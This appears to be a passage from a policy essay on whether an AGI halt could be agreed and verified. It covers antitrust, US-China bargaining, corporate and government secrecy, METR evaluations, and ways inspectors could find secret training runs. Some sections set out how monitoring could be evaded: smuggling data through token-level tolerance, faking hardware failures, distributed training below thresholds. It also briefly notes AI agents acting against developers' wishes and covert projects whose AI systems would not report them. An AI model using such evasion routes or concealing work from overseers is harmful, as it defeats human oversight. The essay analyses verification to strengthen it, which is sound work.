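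Public agreement with an essay falls short of a contract to hold back products, so the plaintiffs have a lot to prove. Still, the suit shows that antitrust law can penalize companies for keeping a private slowdown agreement but not for breaking it, which is the reverse of what the compliance condition requires. A law ordering every company to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal among themselves.

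The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they want safety talks to go ahead under a different structure. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, antitrust law doesn't explain why they have done so little of it. But a halt would require companies to agree to delay products, which is legally much harder than sharing safety research.

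### The United States and China

Amodei warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, so even if every American company slowed down, they could do so only for as long as their lead lasted. He also hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months, so most of the time he wants would have to come from an agreement with China.

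The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed his appeal as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes the response partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economy. Singer expects that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. That change would move China from the first game to the second.

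China has a further reason for suspicion, because a halt would preserve the United States' lead. China would give up its chance to catch up, while the United States would give up only the chance to extend that lead. Smaller AI companies could make the same complaint about a halt that their larger rivals had requested. Any bargain would probably have to compensate the side that is behind, perhaps with access to chips or a share in the benefits of existing systems. Amodei wants to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which rules out offering chips, the most obvious compensation.

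The one modest step the two governments have taken is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September during a Chinese state visit. Amodei (2026) welcomed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The hotline doesn't limit research, but reports of models escaping control could persuade each side that the other takes the danger seriously. In an assurance game, that would raise p, which is how likely each side thinks the other is to stop. However, neither government has said it wants to stop.

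### Collapsing restraint or demand for a rule?

Many people would take these events as proof that companies abandon restraint when they compete. Companies ignored the 2023 letter, Anthropic withdrew its promise, and the companies whose leaders endorsed a slowdown in September ended the month by signing an accord that doesn't require one. On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products designed to make AI more independent, and the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings, according to Basu. If companies can't keep voluntary promises with their rivals watching, governments may struggle to trust them under a treaty.

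The same events also fit a demand for a binding rule. The employees asked for tools that would work across the whole industry. Leicht says government would have to turn any industry consensus into law to make sure nobody defects, since one major developer outside the consensus would leave almost as much risk as before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry should not police itself, and points out that the company calling for a slower pace is also winning the race. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. Someone in an assurance game would likewise refuse to stop alone but ask for a guarantee that everyone will stop.

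A leading company that profits from a frozen market has less to gain by breaking the halt, so its market position matters more for enforcement than the self-interested motive Sacks suspects. The companies most tempted to cheat would be those that were behind when the halt took effect.

The failure of voluntary promises is only weak evidence that a halt with inspections and penalties would fail, because no such halt on AI has yet existed. The demand for a rule also does not extend to a halt. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, but the company itself would make that judgment. A developer who wants to go more slowly still expects to build AGI, and would gain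 by breaking a rule that permanently forbade it.

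## How does competitive secrecy undermine both precaution and relinquishment?

Anyone who breaks a halt has to conceal it, and AI companies already conceal much of their most valuable work from competitors. This secrecy weakens precaution because scientists cannot judge a danger without evidence. It also weakens relinquishment because it makes forbidden work easier to hide, leads rivals to expect cheating, and gives even honest developers a reason to keep inspectors out.

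### Alarms that come late or rest on rumour

A precautionary rule depends on someone noticing a possible harm and showing others why it is plausible. Outside scientists can buy and test most products, but a company may use an AI model internally before selling it, or never sell it at all. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could study the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May, covering a period that ended in mid-March. Readers could learn METR's conclusions but could not test the models themselves.

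METR later assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

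Outsiders therefore know the estimate, its rough range and which points depend on hidden evidence, but they cannot check whether that evidence supports the estimate. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey of how staff used its models.

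Secrecy can also delay a warning. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In a private version, the company called it plausible that AI had more than doubled the pace, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That judgment became public on November 5, about 16 weeks after July 15. A precautionary rule that depended on public evidence would not have applied during those weeks, when the models could have been helping to build their successors.

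When evidence is scarce, people rely on fragments of it. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Brinsa points out that a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run. If someone had leaked only the polls, outsiders might have believed that AI was progressing 12 times as fast as before.

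Secrecy also makes shared errors more likely among the scientists whose warnings a precautionary rule would count. Those with the best evidence work for a handful of companies and have a financial interest in them, while scientists outside those companies rely on the same few public documents.

### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

Governments keep secrets about AI too. Around August 1, 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. Allen (2026), writing for the nonprofit Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the group sued for information about the framework,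 its legal basis and the companies taking part.

The 132 pages that the government released in September revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On October 30 it withheld all 30 of the remaining records it had found, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply. Outsiders could learn from it that the framework is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", but not which models it covers, how officials test them or what result would lead officials to object.

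Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But that doesn't explain why the government should hide the legal basis or the list of participants. Allen argues that officials are now choosing which companies can release products. The government calls the framework voluntary, and outsiders lack the documents to determine which account is right. Scientists also cannot tell whether a model has met the conditions for intervention when they don't know them.

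### Cover for forbidden work

Under a halt, refusing to let inspectors into a building would be suspicious only if honest developers normally let them in. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a laboratory is doing forbidden work, and that a guilty laboratory would always refuse. If 90% of innocent laboratories would also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance of guilt from 2% to only 2.2%. If just 5% of innocent laboratories would refuse, it raises the chance to 29%. Widespread commercial secrecy protects cheats even when nobody intends it to, much as genuine civilian research helped hide the Soviet biological weapons programme.

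Overseers who watched only for new products would miss a company that trained a forbidden model and used it internally. They would also struggle to confirm that a company was holding back. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Customers wouldn't notice if Anthropic broke either promise, because they have the same models as before. An evaluator with access to its records might notice, but a competitor would have to trust that evaluator.

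### Rivals who assume the worst

With the payoffs used earlier, each side in the assurance game should stop if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to stop. Suppose both have stopped, but neither can prove it, and each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other has stopped. Each expects 0.6 points from staying stopped and 0.8 from resuming, so both resume, although both would have preferred the halt.

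When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, and asked in turn, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes his answer to show that governments disagree about whether they can safely hold back. A Chinese official could ask the same question about the United States, where companies hold unreleased models and the government will not publish its testing framework.

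Secrecy might occasionally calm a race, because a company that doesn't know about a competitor's breakthrough won't rush to match it. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, information about rivals' capabilities could likewise increase the danger. But a halt requires each side to know that the other is complying, which it can know without learning how capable the other's models are.

### Why an honest developer might refuse inspection

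Inspectors who see how a company trains its models may tell someone else, deliberately or by accident. If the company's secrets are worth $20 billion and each inspection has a 2% chance of exposing them, the expected loss per inspection is $400 million. A company that has done nothing wrong may therefore still refuse to be inspected.

Anthropic gave a similar reason for refusing British lawmakers the full METR report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter of December 4 that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons committee that had requested the report, replied the same day that Anthropic's reasons for not publishing the material did not justify refusing to share it with a committee in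 confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety.

The company's argument has a safety rationale. If Anthropic has found ways to accelerate AI research, publishing them would also help less careful developers and leave less time for safety work. But a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions, so outsiders cannot infer the motive from them. Byrne's request also reduces the risk of the methods spreading but does not remove it, because each additional reader could leak them.

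Companies have been more open about other subjects. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. In the exercise with four companies in early 2026, METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Companies are probably more open about these subjects because evidence about a model's bad behaviour is little help in building one, while evidence about what makes research faster comes close to instructions for doing so. Companies therefore tend to be most secretive about AI that improves AI, which is also what most worries many advocates of a halt.

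In 2000, Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action that verification would bring. He thought the critical issue was making enough transparency acceptable to people with proprietary information. He suggested new intellectual property protection, which would help against a domestic competitor that a company can sue, but would do little against a foreign government that learned a method from an inspector and used it in a secret laboratory. A more robust solution is to verify compliance without revealing the secret to the inspector.

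### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check a data centre's declared work without exposing it. Their method uses hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. The same data always produce the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data or, in practice, find different data that match it. A company can therefore hand over a hash now and the data later, and an inspector can tell whether the company changed the data in between.

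The inspector and the data centre's operator would install gateway devices on all the data links between the computing cluster and the outside world. The procedure has six steps:

1. Data pass through the gateway in small packets. Incoming packets reach it after the data centre has removed the encryption that protected them on the internet.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header, its addressing information, where the operator could hide a message. Some of the new values have to be random. For these, each side's machine commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
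3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which prevents the operator from signalling through the gaps between them.
4. The gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter on that cable gives the operator a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is going out.
5. The operator stores the original data itself.
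6. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, for example at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results. The inspector learns whether the records were accurate but doesn't see the data.

Both sides can monitor the gateway's inputs and outputs, so neither has to trust a processor the other supplied. This would help the United States and China, because experts have no sure way to prove that a chip contains no hidden circuit.

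The inspector also needs to check only a small sample. If the operator has falsified one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200). That number is enough however much data the cluster sends.

### What the fingerprints would miss

The design still needs testing on real hardware, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The largest gap they identify is in AI-generated text. Small numerical differences make computations hard to repeat exactly, so the inspector has to accept slight mismatches. An operator could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, a word or piece of a word.

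A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could then smuggle out 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes computations exactly repeatable would reduce the amount of data that could be smuggled out, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for its own model.

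A second weakness, which matters more for a halt, is that the gateway doesn't directly detect undeclared work. It is meant to catch the results as they leave the building, so an operator could train a forbidden model and keep it inside, where it might design better chips or a better successor. An operator could also send out very short results. Faking hardware failures at the normal rate could transmit about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly one sentence, which might be enough to report which of several designs worked. Detecting the hidden work would require further checks inside the cluster, such as monitoring the links between chips or accounting for how much computing each chip has done.

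The scheme also assumes that guards or sensors have sealed off every other route out of the building, including radio signals and power lines. It doesn't determine which declared work is legal, and it can't find data centres that nobody has declared. But at declared sites, it would make honest developers less reluctant to accept inspection, and their cooperation would make a refusal more suspicious. It would not help scientists decide whether AGI is dangerous, because a hash contains no usable information about what a model can do.

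### Whistleblowers and staff who leave

Staff can report a secret project that technical checks miss. If each person on the project has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so within five years is about 92% with 500 people and 22% with 50. These chances would be lower if the staff believed in the project or feared prison, as they might on a military one.

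AI could make leaks rarer by replacing some of the people who might leak. METR judged that AI probably accounted for most of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress by October 2026. Brinsa reports that staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously in parts of model training. If this continues, a secret project may need far fewer human researchers, and its AI systems might not report it.

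Staff who change jobs also take secrets with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, largely refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements still apply, but an engineer cannot forget which approaches failed at a former employer. These leaks help rivals more than regulators, because the new employer has little reason to report what it has learned.

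A whistleblower can go directly to the authorities, and California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks. A confidential report need not reveal technical details to competitors. It also gives an inspector a reason to look at a particular building, which makes it more useful than a rumour in the press. But a government has little incentive to act on reports about its own secret project.

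### Would openness help?

If developers published everything, scientists could examine the evidence of danger and forbidden work would be harder to disguise, but developers would also be giving the technology away. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies, and a published training method helps a covert project as much as a legitimate one. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. A publication that saved the nearest Chinese company three months of work would halve that gain.

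One reason Anthropic gave for delaying its next model was to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A halt would depend on this kind of security, because anyone who stole an advanced model could continue developing it in secret.

Developers could publish some facts at less risk, such as the size of a training run, the date staff began using a new model and the results of safety tests. These facts help outsiders judge danger or compliance and reveal little about how to build the model. They do show competitors what is possible, which may encourage them to try harder. Publishing the legal basis for a government's testing framework would not have that drawback.

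Evidence like the material that Anthropic redacted is harder to handle, because it reveals both the danger and the method. Trusted evaluators could examine it in confidence, but the public would then have to rely on the evaluators' independence. METR's September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own and approved the final text, but Anthropic had the opportunity to edit it.

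Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Under a halt, evaluators would need a legal right to see the evidence, since a developer with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

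## Could inspectors find a secret AGI project?

Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that "data centers and chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint". Koonin's claim that AI development gives inspectors nothing like a reactor to visit is largely true of ideas, code and finished models, but not of hardware. Whether inspectors could find a secret project therefore depends mainly on how many chips it needs.

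### What a large training run needs

Developers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips for months. They usually put the chips in one place so that the chips can exchange results quickly and technicians can repair them.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the process that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today. A covert project therefore has to get its chips from the same factories as everyone else, or from someone who already owns some.

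Suppose a project gets 40% of the top speed of each H100 chip, or 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, one chip does about 3.46 × 10^21 operations. Training at the US lawmakers' mark of 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 / (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips.

For 10^24 operations, the upper limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the answer is about 290 chips.

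Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 150 megawatts, including servers and network equipment. They also cite Meta's experience of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, when unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At those rates, and at roughly $30,000 a chip, the two projects compare as follows:

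| | 10^26 operations in 100 days | 10^24 operations in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | 290 |
| Power | about 43 megawatts | about 0.4 megawatts |
| Cost of the chips | $870 million | $9 million |
| Interruptions from faults | 14 a day | one a week |

The larger project uses as much electricity as about 35,000 American homes and needs technicians around the clock. The smaller one would fit in about three shipping containers. So the largest training runs do leave traces, but small ones leave almost none.

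The same figures show why detection gets harder as the threshold falls. If efficiency triples each year, the larger project will shrink to the size of the smaller one in a little over four years.

### Finding a building that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, compared how well detection methods work at sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 chips, the site has no distinctive exterior features.

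Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these.

If inspectors screened 20,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have 200 innocent sites to visit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that from 2011 the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year. At that pace, 200 visits would take about 11 years, so an AI inspectorate would have to be much larger. Inspecting an innocent site would still do far less harm than sabotaging it.

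Satellites are better at monitoring known sites than at finding new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a company in the United Arab Emirates that announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new data centre were complete. Images from that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at an xAI data centre that had permission for 15, and the company began removing the extras after public complaints.

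Satellites can't show what the chips inside a building are doing, and they measure capacity only roughly. Estimates for the Memphis site based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. A 43-megawatt training run could easily go undetected within that margin.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, inspectors could not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that researchers have barely studied concealment and that intelligence agencies may have abilities they keep secret.

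Teague and colleagues examined the seabed as a hiding place. They found that a state could power and cool 100,000 underwater chips but would struggle to repair them. Heat-sensing satellites would probably miss such a site once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Monitors would have a better chance of detecting it during construction and repairs, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and few shipyards can build the hulls. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could build such a site if it accepted very high costs and long delays, but would more likely choose underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings. Those are easier to build and maintain, so the difficulty of using the seabed is only partly reassuring.

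### Following the chips

Inspectors could instead try to account for every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a catalogue of methods for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They consider three tasks: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that tests were run on the right model. For the first, they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and several hidden sites could work together as one.

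Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that nobody removes any. Later, chips could report their locations by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Inspectors would then need to visit less often, but only if nobody could extract the secret key that each chip uses to prove its identity.

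According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It traced only 15% to particular buildings, though it looked only for large sites and had no power to demand records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each of those were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for 34 projects of 29,000 chips, or more than 3,000 projects of 290.

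Chips sold before an agreement begins are therefore a serious problem. Most owners are ordinary companies with business to protect and would presumably declare their chips, but a government that expected to sign could set some aside beforehand. Rahman adds that location-reporting features generally can't be added to chips already in use.

However, if every new chip went straight to a monitored site, the hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would have to search for it only once. As a last resort, governments could halt production at the few factories that make the chips. Some hidden chips would also break each year. But a halt that slowed the improvement of new chips would keep the old ones useful for longer, so governments would do well to start keeping records of chips before they negotiate.

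### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the research on verification and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They divide an inspector's work into four questions: whether the owners of declared chips described their work truthfully, whether that work followed the rules, whether they used the same chips for anything else, and whether anyone has undeclared chips. They describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle be used to answer all four.

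| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of the work they do | Much stronger security, and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Research, and new equipment for the strongest versions |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors show whether chips did more work than their owner declared | Research, and secure sites where inspectors can repeat samples of the work |
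| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Little preparation |
| Interviews | Staff reveal violations by accident or contradict each other | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

If each layer independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it 88% of the time, and the three that rely on people would catch it 66% of the time. Independence is a generous assumption, because a state could weaken all three layers that rely on people at once by using a small, loyal and closely watched team. The technical layers would help most against such a state, but they aren't ready.

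Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features in leading companies' chips, and the flaws are often permanent. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. External devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips.

Sensors outside the chips are less precise, though. If they left 5% of the work unexplained at a declared site with 100,000 H100s, that would equal the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could do 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 17 times the draft agreement's limit. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

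They also warn that a violator will exploit the weakest part of an inspection system. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching forbidden work at declared sites but only a 20% chance of finding undeclared ones, a careful violator would build an undeclared site, and the real chance of detection would be 20%.

Estimates of how long the technical layers would take depend on how much effort governments make. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judges that with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the methods in their catalogue need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology.

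The simplest form of access is to watch a switched-off data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, they can insist that its owner turn it off, and then check that it stays off. In this respect, a strict halt is easier to verify than a rule that permits some kinds of AI work and forbids others. But turning chips off would end the services they provide, which would add to the domestic opposition Koonin predicts.

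### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can now divide training among distant sites that exchange results only occasionally. Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could use this approach to exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while keeping each site below every proposed reporting limit. Rahman works for the institute that published the draft agreement, so this criticism comes from a supporter of the proposal.

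The finding is best supported for models of modest size. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied trained a model with 72 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a little under half the draft agreement's limit. Results for larger runs are extrapolations. The 72-billion-parameter model is about the size of the one in Koonin's example, so his claim that nobody would notice such a project looks sound.

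A halt could also make slow training more attractive. Today a developer who spends years on one training run will lose to a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting, in years:

T = 1 / (g_chips + g_methods + g_spending),

where each g is a yearly rate of growth. At recent rates, chips give 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, methods become 3 times as efficient and spending grows 3.5 times. The natural logarithms of those numbers add up to 2.67, so T is about four and a half months. Under the draft agreement, Rahman assumes that the three would grow by only 6%, 50% and 3% a year, and T becomes about two years. Over two years, a project needs only about 4,000 chips and 6 megawatts to do 10^26 operations, which puts it below the size that satellites reliably detect. On the other hand, it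 gives whistleblowers and inspectors seven times as long to expose it.

Rahman rates six countermeasures, none of them highly against a state. Three rate as medium: a registry of chips that also checks their locations, surprise inspections, and a reporting limit that counts a site's memory as well as its speed. The memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality, and more sites mean more staff who might talk. Whistleblower programmes rate highly against companies and other private groups but poorly against states. Monitoring internet traffic would hardly work against anyone, because most traffic is encrypted and the amount of data involved is unremarkable. Capping internet speeds would hinder private evaders but severely burden everyone else.

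Spreading out a project makes each site harder to see but increases the number of purchases, buildings and people that could reveal it. This would probably not be worthwhile for a company, but it might be for a government that can order its own agencies to keep quiet.

### Research that needs few chips

Some advocates of a halt want restrictions on research, which are harder to verify than limits on training. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models from 2024. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or with about 10^21 operations in total, which eight H100s could do in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

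But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team could collect promising ideas with few chips, then need far more to find out which ones work at scale. Scher suggests catching the team at that stage by having inspectors review the code for training runs at monitored sites and look for undeclared methods. This would not stop a team with its own large secret site.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking research: eight aimed at secret projects, twelve at organisations that have declared themselves, five at how declared chips are used, and three at stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Governments could start a few of them quickly. Whistleblower programmes could copy the one run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Like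 these programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work need no new technology. Governments could also require several employees of each company to sign statements that it was following the rules, although Scher expects these to be useless against a skilled violator.

The five checks on declared chips are the furthest from ready:

- Reviewing training code requires confidence that the code under review is the code that ran.
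- Programs that scan what people ask AI systems to do may miss requests in disguise.
- Methods for proving which data went into a model need more research.
- Measurements of power and memory use may not separate forbidden experiments from permitted ones.
- Existing chips can't reliably prove which model they are running, so inspectors can't yet confine them to an approved list.

Automated review of a company's code has similar problems, because developers might trick the reviewing program. Lie detectors are unreliable. Testing models for unexplained improvements could give inspectors a reason to investigate, but they would need access to the models, which a secret project would not provide.

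Research restrictions could work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut work on the most advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Suppose work fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion. Efficiency that had tripled each year would then grow by about 12% a year, and the computation needed for a given result would take about 42 years, instead of four, to fall from 10^26 operations to 10^24. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the researchers who carried on would be the most determined ones.

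AI systems that do research themselves weaken this argument. The threat of prison doesn't deter a program, and a program is easier to copy and hide than a person. Scher notes that most AI research has needed both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the experts' work. To enforce research restrictions, a government would therefore have to keep both chips and these AI systems from violators.

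### What closer surveillance would cost

Every method of finding smaller projects means watching more people. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to the most advanced AI probably number in the tens of thousands, but that the total could reach tens of millions if governments counted all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. A screening method that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 would put 30 innocent people under suspicion in a group of 30,000, and 30,000 in a group of 30 million.

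Some of Scher's mechanisms would be very intrusive, including monitoring software on work computers, secure offices that ban personal phones, undercover operations and lie-detector tests. Scanning everything people type into AI systems would also affect ordinary users, many of whom discuss their health, work and relationships. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programmes much less dangerous.

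Baker and colleagues see their focus on large projects partly as a protection against government overreach. They also suggest that inspectors receive little more than the result of each test, and that no single party be able to switch off another's chips. They advise against developing better lie detectors because they could be abused. These safeguards are easiest to keep when the forbidden activity needs thousands of chips. The 16-chip limit in the draft agreement would spare individual researchers with a few chips but would bring many universities and small companies under monitoring.

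### What inspectors could find, by size of project

The table gives a rough judgement for each size, assuming the violator is a capable state and the chips are similar to H100s. Companies would be easier to catch at every size, because their governments can demand their records and question their staff.

| Chips in the project | Operations in 100 days | With methods available now | After years of preparation |
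|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | over 3.5 × 10^26 | Probably found | Very probably found |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^26 | Found unless the state hides it well | Probably found, if governments track nearly all chips |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25 | Found mainly through informants or suspicious purchases | Uncertain, and dependent on how many old chips are missing |
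| 100 to 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^24 | Probably escapes | Probably escapes, unless someone talks |
| Fewer than 100 | under 3.5 × 10^23 | Escapes | Escapes |

Inspectors' chances of finding a secret AGI project depend on how much computing power the first AGI will take, which nobody knows. xAI's data centre in Memphis has about 200,000 chips. If AGI needs at least that many, inspectors would have a good chance of finding a secret attempt. A project that began with a stolen model close to AGI would need far fewer chips, because it could skip most of the training.

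Inspectors can deter a violation without being certain to detect it. In the earlier example, where the penalty was four times the gain from cheating, a 25% chance of detection was enough. Inspectors could plausibly reach that level today for projects with tens of thousands of chips, provided they found the project before it succeeded. They probably could not for projects with a few hundred chips, even after years of work, and each improvement in training methods would increase the number of dangerous projects that need so few.

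## What does the record of earlier bans show?

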